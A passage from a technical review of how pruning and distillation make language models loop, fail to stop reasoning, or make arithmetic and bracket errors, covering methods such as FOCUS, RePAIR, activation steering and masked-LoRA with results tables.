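The result for greedy decoding is more convincing than the one for sampling. Greedy decoding always continues the same text in the same way, so without the replacement every loop would have come back. Under sampling, the model makes new random choices when it rewrites a text, so some loops would have disappeared even with the original two tokens. Lee and colleagues don't report a control that rewrites the texts without changing any tokens, so the share of the improvement under sampling that is due to the replacement is unknown.

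About 40% of the greedy loops returned in some form after the replacement, so entering a loop more than once is too common to safely leave out of the bound.

The experiment used the dense model only, so it doesn't show that pruned models escape as easily. Engineers also can't use the same method while a model is writing, because nobody can tell where a loop began until it has repeated. Lee and colleagues therefore tried to build the correction into training.

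### How pruning and distillation might raise both risks

Lee and colleagues argue that pruning and ordinary distillation make a model more likely to enter loops and to stay in them. The standard distillation loss at each position is the KL divergence KL(q‖p), where q is the teacher's distribution and p is the student's.

This loss weights each token by the probability the teacher gives it, so tokens with very low teacher probability have little direct effect on the loss. If a pruned student cannot copy a teacher distribution with several separate peaks, it may spread its probability over everything in between, including tokens the teacher would almost never write. Lee and colleagues call this leakage, and argue that some of these tokens get into the nucleus and start loops.

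One proposed explanation for why repetition loops persist concerns points in the text where the teacher model gives several continuations similar probabilities. If pruning blurs the difference between contexts, one continuation may come to dominate, leaving little probability of escaping the loop.

The distillation loss should work against this second problem. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. A student that leaks probability to the unlikely token, with 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, has a KL divergence of 0.15. A student that nearly loses one of the good alternatives, with 0.88, 0.10 and 0.02, has a KL divergence of 0.49. Distillation penalizes the lost alternative about three times as heavily, so if alternatives do collapse, pruning is the more likely cause.

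Little of this chain has been measured directly. Lee and colleagues found that pruned models loop more than dense ones, even after fine-tuning, but they illustrated the spreading of probability with a simple curve rather than a language model. They didn't report how much probability leaks in a pruned model or how often leaked tokens start loops.

Two of their other results are evidence against a large role for distillation. The pruned Llama-3.1-8B had 3-gram repetition of 12.9% after training on example text alone and 13.3% when distillation was added. They also tried ToDi, a distillation method that mixes the usual KL divergence with its reverse, KL(p‖q). The reverse form heavily penalizes a student for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability, so it should reduce leakage. ToDi lowered the share of looping texts only from 7.3% to 6.7%.

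Lee and colleagues measured persistence, but only in artificial loops. They took 1,000 pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia, kept the first as an opening and repeated the second ten times. The pruned model's persistence rose quickly and stayed high after ordinary distillation, but rose more slowly with their new methods. For this test, however, they counted all tokens outside the loop as escape mass, including those that nucleus sampling would never draw. Their measure is therefore the probability of the next token in the loop, and it can suggest that the model might escape even when nucleus sampling can only continue the loop.

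Artificial loops may also differ from natural ones. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) studied Pythia, a family of small open models, producing the same repeated text either by falling into a loop after an ordinary opening or after being given two copies of the text. The models assigned natural loops high probabilities from the start, while the probabilities for artificial loops started low and climbed. The two kinds of loop also relied partly on different attention heads. A method that works on artificial loops, which DITTO also trains on, may therefore work less well on natural ones.

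### FOCUS

FOCUS changes the distillation loss by giving each token a weight that depends on its teacher probability:

L_FOCUS = τ² Σᵥ w(v) q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

w(v) = q(v)^β + (1 − q(v))^γ

The distillation temperature τ smooths the teacher's probabilities, and β and γ control the weighting. Lee and colleagues show that distilling with this weighting is equivalent to distilling from an altered teacher whose probabilities are w(v)q(v), rescaled to sum to one.

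They describe FOCUS as concentrating on tokens the teacher is confident about, so that less probability leaks to the rest. The formula doesn't seem to do this, because the weight is high for tokens with a probability near 0 as well as near 1, and lowest in between. With β = γ = 2, if the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, their weights are 0.52, 0.58 and 0.82. Applying these weights changes the probabilities to 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14, which makes the distribution flatter and raises the least probable token the most.

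Lee and colleagues set β to 15, which makes the first part of the weight negligible unless a token is almost certain. For other tokens, the weight is about (1 − q)^γ, which falls as the teacher's confidence rises if γ is positive. FOCUS may therefore work by keeping more alternatives available rather than by preventing leakage. Consistent with this, they found that on 200 responses written by the teacher, the student's nucleus averaged 148.6 tokens with ordinary distillation and 202.1 with FOCUS.

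A model trained only on a flatter target could become incoherent. FOCUS has a weight of just 0.05 in the total loss, alongside ordinary training on the correct next token. Raising the weight to 0.1 made perplexity much worse, and weights above 0.1 reduced repetition only slightly more.

### RePAIR

RePAIR teaches the model to prefer a good continuation to a loop. Lee and colleagues made the training pairs in four steps:

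1. The pruned model continues a text.
2. If one repeated phrase covers more than 30% of the result, the program finds where the repetition starts.
3. The looping text from that point on becomes the negative example.
4. The dense model continues from the same point with nucleus sampling, and its text becomes the positive example.

For each continuation, they calculate the average negative log-probability per token, ℓ⁺ for the positive example and ℓ⁻ for the negative. A lower value means that the model finds the text more probable. The loss for a pair is:

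L_RePAIR = max(0, m + ℓ⁺ − ℓ⁻)

The loss is zero once the good text is easier to predict than the loop by at least the margin m. Suppose m is 1. Loops are easy to predict, so a model might start with ℓ⁻ = 0.5 and ℓ⁺ = 2.5, for a loss of 3. If training changes these to 3.2 and 2.0, the gap of 1.2 exceeds the margin, so the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

RePAIR shows the model what to write instead of repeating itself, which a plain penalty on repetition does not do. It also needs few examples. Lee and colleagues collected 12,000 pairs, but training on about 4,000 reduced repetition nearly as much.

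The researchers credited RePAIR's success to correcting the model exactly where a loop begins. They used the same pairs to compare it with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method for training a model to prefer one answer to another. Without distillation or FOCUS, 3-gram repetition was 12.9% after ordinary fine-tuning, 9.8% after DPO and 8.3% after RePAIR. Perplexity was 23.1, 23.3 and 23.7, respectively, so RePAIR had the least repetition but slightly higher perplexity.

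The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correcting the onset. Both methods used continuations that start at the onset, and RePAIR's loss averages over the whole continuation, so the first two tokens count no more than the rest. The methods also differ in ways that could explain the result. For example, DPO adds up log-probabilities instead of averaging them and measures the student's preference relative to the teacher's.

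*Antislop* (2025) developed a method that does act on a single token, to remove overused phrases. Each training example stops just before the unwanted phrase, and the model learns to prefer other tokens at that position. *Jais 3* (2026) describes using the same method against loops in six unpruned models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, taking examples from each model's own looping text. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) also collects loops from a model's own output, but applies an unlikelihood penalty to the repeated segment. The penalty applies only after the text that led to the loop, so the model can still use the same words elsewhere.

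### Results after 25% pruning

Lee and colleagues removed 25% of the width of Llama-3.1-8B with LLM-Pruner, then retrained it with LoRA for two passes over Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, using the dense model as the teacher. Each version then generated 100-token continuations of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, using nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. CREP is the share of texts in which one repeated phrase reaches the 30% threshold.

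| Training | Perplexity | MAUVE | CREP | 3-gram repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | 21.69 | 0.61 | 7.30% | 13.28% |
| + unlikelihood | 21.67 | 0.61 | 5.37% | 11.79% |
| + ScaleGrad | 21.69 | 0.66 | 7.80% | 12.87% |
| + DITTO | 22.07 | 0.63 | 5.27% | 11.38% |
| + RePAIR | 22.05 | 0.68 | 2.23% | 8.36% |
| FOCUS | 22.32 | 0.64 | 1.73% | 6.22% |
| + unlikelihood | 23.20 | 0.69 | 0.77% | 4.30% |
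| + ScaleGrad | 22.71 | 0.70 | 0.87% | 4.86% |
| + DITTO | 22.88 | 0.72 | 0.50% | 4.49% |
| + RePAIR | 23.12 | 0.73 | 0.57% | 3.68% |

FOCUS made the largest difference. It cut CREP by about three-quarters on its own, and every method worked better with FOCUS than with ordinary distillation. RePAIR was clearly the best addition to ordinary distillation, but its lead mostly disappeared with FOCUS. DITTO's CREP was then lower than RePAIR's by less than one text in a thousand, while RePAIR had the lowest 3-gram repetition. The Wikipedia articles themselves scored 2.6%.

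The combination of FOCUS and RePAIR raised perplexity by about 7%. Average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests hardly changed, at 60.9% compared with 60.4% for distillation. These tests involve no writing, so they don't measure whether longer answers became more or less accurate.

The older methods reduced repetition less here than their original results might suggest. One reason may be the decoding rule, since Xu and colleagues' large improvements came with greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues also used only the token-level form of unlikelihood training. The sequence-level form, which had reduced repetition most in Xu and colleagues' comparison, needed too much memory.

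The improvement carried over to other models and kinds of pruning. After Lee and colleagues removed seven layers from Llama-3.2-3B, CREP was 10.6% with ordinary distillation and 0.8% with FOCUS and RePAIR. For a width-pruned Qwen2.5-3B, the same change in training lowered CREP from 6.7% to 0.4%. The larger Llama-2-13B looped in only 1.1% of texts after ordinary distillation, so there was little room for improvement.

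Lee and colleagues compared their methods only with other forms of training, but engineers can also break loops while a model writes. DRY, a popular tool, lowers the probability of any token that would extend a copied passage. Chen and Wang found that it left some loops in tables and other structured text, and lowered accuracy on math problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. They replaced its rule with one that counts how often the same continuation has occurred. Accuracy returned to normal, and only 1 of 1,800 structured texts looped until the length limit. They didn't test pruned models. Breaking loops this way needs no retraining, but it doesn't improve what the model writes next.

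### Heavier pruning

Lee and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test after removing 35% and 45% of the width. Together, the FOCUS and RePAIR results show that a model can stop looping and still write badly.

| Pruning ratio | Perplexity | MAUVE | 3-gram repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.12 | 0.73 | 3.68% |
| 35% | 27.12 | 0.70 | 3.22% |
| 45% | 34.12 | 0.46 | 3.40% |

Repetition stayed close to the human level at all three ratios, but at 45% MAUVE fell well below the 0.61 that ordinary distillation reached at 25%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to lost capacity, which their methods were not meant to restore. They report neither CREP nor ordinary distillation results at the two higher ratios, so we can't tell how much the new methods helped there.

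### What the judge preferred

Lee and colleagues also had a GPT model with 120 billion parameters compare pairs of texts from the 25% experiment. They instructed it to make less repetition its first priority and to penalize loops heavily. If its choice changed when they swapped the order of the texts, they counted a tie. As mentioned earlier, ordinary distillation and FOCUS tied at 40.1% each, although distillation had produced four times as many looping texts.

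The tie suggests that FOCUS may have made texts without loops slightly worse. Suppose the judge always preferred a text without a loop to one with a loop, and the two versions looped independently. FOCUS would then have won about 7.2% of the comparisons because of loops and lost about 1.6%. To tie overall, ordinary distillation must have won more of the remaining comparisons (38.5% of the total, against 32.9% for FOCUS). If the judge compared all 1,000 pairs, this gap is about twice the expected random error, so it is only suggestive. One possible cause is the flatter target that FOCUS trains on, which could lead a model to choose odd words more often.

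FOCUS with RePAIR did modestly better than FOCUS alone, winning 41.4% of comparisons and losing 36.0%. Against FOCUS with DITTO, it won 38.3% and lost 37.4%, effectively a draw. Lee and colleagues don't report how the full combination did against ordinary distillation, the comparison that would matter most to someone deciding whether to use it.

The judge's prompt also left out the passage that the two continuations were meant to continue, so the judge could assess style and repetition but not whether a text followed from its opening. Unlikelihood training had failed on that last point in Xu and colleagues' tests, where the least repetitive text often strayed from the subject.

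## Reasoning models that find the answer and do not stop

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long solution, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Their developers train them with reinforcement learning, which samples several attempts at a problem and makes the successful ones more probable. The chain of thought ends with an end-of-thinking token, and the text after that token is the answer. A model that never writes the token gives no answer, even if its reasoning is correct.

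Most research on pruning reasoning models uses R1-Distill, a family of smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's written solutions. Their chains of thought can be very long. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that those of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 386 tokens on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and about 12,800 on the competition problems of AIME 2024.

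### More room for errors

A long chain of thought gives pruning errors more chances to do harm. Suppose a pruned model has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of entering a loop it can't leave. The risk is 1% over 100 tokens and 63% over 10,000. Each mistake also stays in the text the model reads for the rest of its reasoning. But a longer chain can also give the model more chances to correct a mistake before it answers.

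Ordinary calibration data adds to the problem because it usually consists of web text or prompts, while most of the tokens a reasoning model processes are ones it wrote itself. In *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025) used SparseGPT to zero half the weights of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. With web text for calibration, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.6% to 74.4%, and the test time rose from 23 to 135 minutes because the model wrote much more. When they calibrated on math problems and the dense model's own chains of thought, accuracy was 90.0% and the test took 35 minutes.

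Width pruning also lengthens reasoning. Jing and colleagues removed 20% of the weights in the layers of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by deleting whole MLP neurons. On GSM8K, the average chain of thought doubled to 799 tokens, although accuracy fell only from 87.6% to 85.7%. Nearly all the extra length was in answers that the model finished. Jing and colleagues call this redundant reasoning, meaning text that a shorter correct solution would leave out. On AIME, incomplete reasoning was the more serious problem. The share of answers cut off at the length limit rose by 13 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 14.

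*OS-Pruner* (2026) notes that dense reasoning models often continue past the point where they could have given the right answer. Pruning makes this tendency worse, and at high sparsity the extra text can become pure repetition. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (Zhang et al.), R1-Distill-Qwen-32B repeated a block of several sentences at 70% sparsity and a single sentence at 80%, in both cases until it reached the length limit.

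### Unfinished or wrong

Nguyen and colleagues studied the failure to stop in six models: three sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and two sizes of OpenThinker3, another open reasoning model. They applied unstructured pruning, mainly with SparseGPT calibrated on the models' own reasoning, and let each model write up to 16,384 tokens. They tested the models on 262 of the harder problems in MATH-500, the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 95 programming problems from LiveCodeBench.

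To separate a failure to stop from a failure to reason, they looked at problems that the dense version of each model had solved. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Sparsity | Correct | Unfinished | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| | 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50% | 89.2% | 2.4% | 8.4% |
| | 60% | 74.3% | 16.4% | 9.3% |
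| OpenThinker3-7B | 50% | 79.3% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| | 60% | 63.6% | 29.8% | 6.6% |

When sparsity rose from 50% to 60%, almost all the additional failures were answers that the model didn't finish. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that much of the reasoning ability survives moderate pruning.

The other two tests support this less clearly. On LiveCodeBench, the share of unfinished answers from the 7B model rose from 11% to 48%, but the share of finished answers that were correct also fell, from 73% to 48%. On AIME, accuracy among finished answers fell from 78% to 62%. This measure probably also overstates the model's ability, because hard problems take longer to solve, and the answers that ran out of tokens may be the ones the model was most likely to get wrong.

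### Four times as many tokens

A model might fail to finish only because the token limit is too low. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on AIME 2025 by letting the unfinished answers continue to 65,536 tokens.

| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Unfinished at 16,384 tokens | Unfinished at 65,536 tokens | Accuracy at 16,384 tokens | Accuracy at 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20.0% | 3.3% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
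| 50% sparsity | 42.5% | 12.5% | 30.0% | 30.8% |
| 60% sparsity | 56.7% | 48.3% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 70% sparsity | 80.8% | 80.8% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

At 60% and 70% sparsity, most of the unfinished answers never ended, which is consistent with the model being stuck. At 50%, 36 of the 51 unfinished answers did end when the model had more tokens, but only two were correct, so failing to stop was not why the other 34 were wrong. The dense model likewise finished 20 more answers and got none of them right. AIME is hard for a model of this size, so the result could differ on easier problems.

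### Right answers in unfinished reasoning

On MATH-500, many unfinished chains of thought contained the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues used a program to search for the correct value in sentences with phrases such as "thus the answer" or "so we get". The program's results matched a language model's judgments on 96% of a sample of 250 chains. At 60% sparsity, the program found the answer in 41.4% of the 7B model's unfinished chains and 39.2% of the 14B model's. In the 7B model, the answer typically first appeared after about 2,100 tokens, and the model then wrote another 14,000.

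Stopping in time would recover only part of the lost accuracy. The 7B model scored 85.1% before pruning and 70.2% at 60% sparsity. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that counting every unfinished chain that stated the right answer as correct would raise the score to 75.2%, recovering a third of the loss. The 41.4% share implies a gain of about 9 points, or three-fifths of the loss. The two figures are inconsistent, perhaps because the calculation used a stricter rule for what counts as stating an answer. Both are somewhat too high, since a chain can state the right answer and later replace it with a wrong one.

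### Replaying the dense model's reasoning

One possible cause is that pruning damages the model's ability to predict the end-of-thinking token. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues fed each pruned model the dense model's correct chains of thought, up to the point where the dense model had stopped. They then measured the probability that the pruned model gave to the end-of-thinking token. The averages on MATH-500 were:

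| Model | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.992 | 0.630 | 0.015 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.040 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.998 | 0.907 | 0.130 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 0.992 | 0.983 | 0.578 |

At 60% sparsity, the three larger models would almost always stop in the right place if given the dense model's reasoning. At 70%, the signal to stop weakens in the R1-Distill-Qwen models. In the 7B version, about seven other tokens were typically more probable than the end-of-thinking token at the stopping point. That token was still billions of times more probable there than earlier in the chain, so some of the signal remains.

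OpenThinker3-7B often failed to stop even though this signal survived pruning. At 70% sparsity, it still gave the token a probability of 0.58 in the replay test, but when it wrote its own reasoning, it failed to finish 99% of the MATH-500 problems that its dense version had solved. The model has to reach a point where stopping makes sense, and its own text rarely did. The replay test doesn't measure how well the signal works after the pruned model's own text, because it uses the dense model's chains, which presumably end in a clear conclusion that makes the next token easy to predict.

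### Repeating or moving on

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether pruning makes repetition more attractive. They took paragraphs in the dense model's reasoning that began with words such as "wait" or "hmm", where a model might either go back over old ground or continue. At each of these points, they compared the probabilities of two continuations, using the first 32 tokens of each. One was a copy of the preceding paragraph, and the other was a new paragraph from the dense model's own reasoning:

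Δ = log P(copy) − log P(new paragraph)

On MATH-500, the average difference in log-probability between the copy and the new paragraph rose from −18.2 in the dense R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to −15.3 at 50% sparsity, −12.0 at 60% and −6.7 at 70%. A difference of −18.2 means the copy is about 80 million times less probable than the new paragraph, and −6.7 means it is about 800 times less probable. In the 1.5B model at 70% sparsity, the copy was more probable than the new paragraph. Randomly chosen paragraphs showed a similar shift, so the effect isn't specific to words like "wait".

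This comparison is biased toward finding a shift. The dense model wrote the new paragraph, so a pruned model that would phrase things differently gives that paragraph a lower probability, even if the pruned model is no more likely to repeat itself.

A second test avoids this problem by letting the pruned model write. Nguyen and colleagues gave it a dense model's chain of thought that had already reached the right answer and let it continue. They labeled a paragraph "cyclic" if it closely matched an earlier one and "progress" otherwise. Two paragraphs matched if at least half of all the distinct 8-word sequences in them appeared in both.

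| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500 | Dense | 50% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 70% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a cyclic paragraph follows progress | 2.5% | 4.7% | 8.6% | 10.5% |
| Chance that a cyclic paragraph follows another | 15.7% | 25.7% | 32.5% | 30.7% |

These rates measure, paragraph by paragraph, how often a model enters a loop and how often it stays in one, and pruning raised both. But if these rates stayed constant, only about 13% of paragraphs would be cyclic at 70% sparsity, so much of the extra text may be aimless reasoning that never repeats itself closely. The measure may also miss some loops, such as those made of very short lines or of sentences that change slightly each time.

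### Steering toward an ending

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy changes the hidden state while the model runs and leaves the weights alone. They call it Termination-Guided Activation Steering. To build it, they again started from dense chains of thought that had already reached the right answer, and had a pruned model continue each one many times. They sorted the continuations into those that finished and those that ran to the limit, and averaged the hidden states in each group. The steering direction r is the difference between the two averages:

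r = average over starting points of (mean hidden state when finished − mean hidden state when unfinished)

Both groups continue the same text, so differences between problems largely cancel out. While the model writes, the method adds this direction to the hidden state h at one layer, for every token:

h′ = h + α · n · r/‖r‖

Here n is the typical length of the hidden state at that layer, and α sets the strength. The researchers used separate math problems to choose values of α between 0.5 and 2. These are large changes, since at α = 1 the added vector is as long as a typical hidden state. One direction per model was enough for all pruning ratios. In the 7B model, directions built at 50%, 60% and 70% sparsity had cosine similarities of at least 0.87.

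Across the six models and three tests, steering raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points in the dense models and 3.7 points at 60% sparsity, where it also shortened the output by 12%. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B improved the most at that sparsity. With steering, it finished 68% of its MATH-500 answers, up from 22%, and scored 30.9%, up from 15.5%. In a more careful test of two 7B models, with 16 attempts per problem, the average gains across four sparsity levels, including the dense model, were only 1.1 to 2.1 points. Three of the four gains were statistically significant.

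Some of these gains could come from chance, because a second attempt at a failed problem sometimes succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues checked this by running the R1-Distill-Qwen models again without steering. At 60% sparsity on MATH-500, 17% of the unfinished answers became correct on a second run, compared with 26% to 44% with steering, depending on the model. For finished but wrong answers, steering did no better than a second run (31% and 32%). The method therefore seems to help models stop without improving their reasoning.

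Training can also shorten reasoning, but pruning makes this harder. Jing and colleagues trained models to prefer short correct solutions. On AIME, the average chain of thought became 35% shorter in the dense model but only 18% shorter in the width-pruned one. The pruned model's accuracy rose from 42.3% to 46.5% on AIME 2024 but fell from 85.7% to 81.9% on GSM8K.

### Steering compared with retraining

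Nguyen and colleagues compared steering with several other remedies. One of the simplest, called forced answer, cuts off the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens (8,192 on MATH-500), adds the end-of-thinking token and prompts the model for its answer.

Masked-LoRA, the only one that retrains the model, applies the LoRA update only to the weights that survived pruning, so that merging it doesn't fill in the zeros:

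W′ = W + s · (PQ ⊙ Ω)

W is the pruned matrix, P and Q are the two thin matrices that LoRA trains, and s is a scaling factor. Ω has a 1 for every surviving weight and a 0 for every deleted one, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. The training texts were correct chains of thought from the dense R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

| MATH-500 accuracy | No remedy | Forced answer | Steering | Masked-LoRA |
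|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 50% sparsity | 83.6% | 81.9% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| 7B, 60% sparsity | 70.2% | 75.0% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
| 7B, 70% sparsity | 21.9% | 43.3% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| 14B, 50% sparsity | 82.4% | 81.1% | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| 14B, 60% sparsity | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 79.0% |
| 14B, 70% sparsity | 15.6% | 31.9% | 22.1% | 58.0% |

Forced answer did better than steering in three of the six cases, which weakens the argument for steering, the more complicated method. But the right cutoff for forced answer depends on the problem. On LiveCodeBench, the same cutoff lowered the dense 14B model's accuracy from 73.2% to 63.4% because it interrupted reasoning the model still needed.

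Retraining had no advantage over steering at 50% sparsity but a clear one under heavier pruning, especially for code. At 60% sparsity, the 7B model scored 14.7% on LiveCodeBench with no remedy, 19.5% with steering and 33.4% with masked-LoRA retraining. On MATH-500, the retrained model finished fewer answers than the steered one (85.5% compared with 88.5%) but scored slightly higher, so retraining must have improved something besides the model's ability to stop.

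The 7B model's gains may partly come from learning from a larger model. That explanation doesn't apply to the 14B model, which trained on reasoning from its own dense version. Retraining took about six GPU-hours for each pruned model, while building a steering direction took about one for each original model.

At 70% sparsity, a model needs more than help with stopping. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that about 70% of the 7B model's unfinished chains on MATH-500 never stated the right answer. On LiveCodeBench, neither the 7B nor the 14B model solved a single problem with steering or forced answer. Masked-LoRA raised the 14B model's LiveCodeBench score from zero to 17.9%, still far below the dense model's 73.2%.

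## Mistakes in fluent text

A pruned model can finish its answer in clear, well-ordered sentences and still get it wrong, and counting repetition would not detect the mistake. In an example from *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, by Shrestha and colleagues, Gary buys 4 chickens and later has 8 times as many, each laying 6 eggs a day. The pruned model is asked how many eggs he collects a week. It correctly finds that he has 32 chickens and sets up the right multiplications, but it writes that 32 × 6 is 364 instead of 192. It then writes that 364 × 7 is 2,448 instead of 2,548.

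### Removing one layer at a time

Shrestha and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by testing Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct with a single layer removed. They did this separately for nearly every layer, using GSM8K, HumanEval+ (short Python programs) and XSum (news summaries).

Some layers hardly mattered, including early ones in Qwen and some of the deeper ones in Llama. Removing others sharply lowered math or code scores. The positions of these more important layers differed between models and between the two tasks, so a layer that is safe to remove for one task may not be for another. XSum scores mostly held up, except where removing a layer damaged the model's text in general.

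Repetition explains some of the drops. Removing layer 2 made Qwen repeat itself more and score much worse. But near the other sharp drops in Qwen and Llama, 4-gram repetition and Self-BLEU stayed low. Incoherent text also scores low on both measures, so the steady XSum scores are better evidence that these models could still write.

Removing layer 24 of Mistral, the layer mentioned earlier, increased repetition without lowering the task scores. Shrestha and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model gave a valid response and then rambled on.

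### Arithmetic in a single token

A wrong sum in a long solution could still be a side effect of bad writing, if an odd word earlier in the solution caused the error. Shrestha and colleagues therefore gave the models 200 short problems such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and looked only at the first token of the answer. They limited the answers to the digits 0 to 9, then checked whether the right digit was the most probable and how much its log-probability had changed. This test doesn't require the model to write out steps or stop at the right point, and the prompt contains none of the model's earlier mistakes.

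Removing layers near the middle of Llama lowered both measures, and the drops roughly matched those on GSM8K. Shrestha and colleagues also removed seven of Qwen's layers at once, about a quarter of them, and compared the single-token test with answers the model wrote freely.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dense model | Seven layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right digit most probable | 96% | 37% |
| Right answer when writing freely | 80% | 22% |

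Accuracy fell by 59 percentage points in the first test and 58 in the second. If the damage came mainly from errors building up as the model wrote, accuracy should have fallen more in the second test. But these answers are short, so the comparison is weak evidence about errors that build up over a full GSM8K solution.

The single-token test is also hard because the model has to do both operations at once, whereas in a written solution it could first note that 7 + 5 = 12. Dense Llama got only about 60% of these problems right, although it solves 79% of GSM8K. A pruned model's low score may therefore overstate how often it would make mistakes when writing out its steps.

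An audit of real GSM8K mistakes better shows how much arithmetic matters. Shrestha and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, classify 100 wrong answers from dense Qwen and 100 from the pruned version after retraining. The dense model solves 89.4% of GSM8K and the retrained one 29.4%, so the classifications can be used to estimate how many errors of each kind each model makes per 100 problems.

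| Type of error | Share of errors, dense | Share of errors, pruned | Per 100 problems, dense | Per 100 problems, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 67% | 66% | 7.1 | 46.6 |
| Arithmetic | 14% | 23% | 1.5 | 16.2 |
| Both | 1% | 5% | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Format, or answer not found | 18% | 6% | 1.9 | 4.2 |

The pruned model makes nearly seven times as many errors as the unpruned one, and about 40 of the 60 extra errors per 100 problems are mistakes in reasoning alone. Shrestha and colleagues emphasize that arithmetic errors make up a larger share of the total after pruning, but lost arithmetic is apparently the smaller part of the damage.

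### Lost or only demoted

The single-token test shows that the model no longer ranks the right digit first, but not whether it has lost the ability to find the digit or ranks it a close second. Wen and colleagues found that many of the short answers a pruned model failed to write were still near the top of its ranking, and the same could be true of these digits.

Their evidence doesn't carry over easily to arithmetic. Third or fourth place is impressive among 151,936 tokens, but a model that ranked the ten digits at random would put the right one in the top four 40% of the time. Drawing several answers is no better as a test, since ten random guesses would include the right digit 65% of the time. A more useful check would be how often the right digit comes second when it doesn't come first, which would happen one time in nine by chance.

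The fall in the digit's log-probability fits either explanation. Retraining raised Qwen's single-token score to 74%, which suggests that some of the ability remained after pruning, although the model may have relearned it.

### One wrong bracket

Small errors are easier to identify in code, because a program that fails to run usually produces an error message. Shrestha and colleagues sorted the failures of Qwen and Mistral into unbalanced parentheses, undefined variables and other invalid syntax. Removing layer 23 of Qwen sharply increased the number of programs with unbalanced parentheses. Removing some layers of Mistral led to malformed markers around the code, which can make a correct program fail its test.

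One program was meant to count how many numbers in a list must change for the list to read the same in both directions. The method was right, but the model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, closing a square bracket with a round one, so the program couldn't run.

Shrestha and colleagues then tested the models on 200 Python expressions, each missing only its final closing bracket, which could be one of three kinds. Dense Qwen chose the right kind 85% of the time. With seven layers removed, it did so 40% of the time, and retraining raised that only to 49.5%. If the three kinds were equally common, random guessing would score 33%. The prompt contains everything needed to choose the bracket, so forgotten facts can't explain the failure. As with the digits, the right bracket may still have been almost as probable as the one the model chose.

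### Neurons for math and code

If particular layers matter so much for math or code, particular neurons might too. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, looked for them in Qwen2.5 models that specialize in math or code. They recorded how strongly each MLP neuron responded to 800 prompts from the model's specialty and to prompts for two other tasks, dialogue and questions about a passage. Each neuron's selectivity is:

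S = (average activation on the specialty − average activation on the other tasks) / standard deviation

A neuron that averages 0.8 on math and 0.5 on the other tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.2, scores 1.5. A negative score means the neuron responds more to dialogue and passages than to math.

Siam and colleagues first removed the least selective neurons, taking the same share from every layer, with no retraining.

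| Neurons removed | 7B math model, GSM8K | 7B code model, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 85.4% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 79.3% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 65.9% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the most selective neurons instead left the models close to failure with 5% gone and completely unable to do their specialty at about 10%. Their answers to questions about passages and in dialogue stayed fairly close to the original model's. Removing the least selective neurons did the most harm to those other tasks.

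The two results are more convincing together than either is alone. Dialogue did not collapse along with math and code, as it should have if the most selective neurons were simply the most important ones for everything. But the specialty answers became incoherent as well as wrong, so the model may need these neurons to write mathematical text, not just to calculate. Siam and colleagues also measured activations only while the model read the prompt, so some of the neurons may help it understand a problem rather than solve it.

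Broken text can also contain a right answer, as with Mistral's layer 24. With the least selective 30% of its neurons removed, the 7B math model solved 68.7% of the GSM8K problems, but 99.7% of its outputs ended in a loop or failed to stop. At least 68% of its outputs must have given a correct answer and then failed to end properly. A program can fix this by stopping the model once it has written its final answer in a box.

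### When the source is in the prompt

Steady scores on XSum don't prove that a pruned model's summaries are accurate, because researchers usually score summaries by how many words they share with a reference. A summary can share most of its words with the reference and still contain a hallucination, a statement the source doesn't support.

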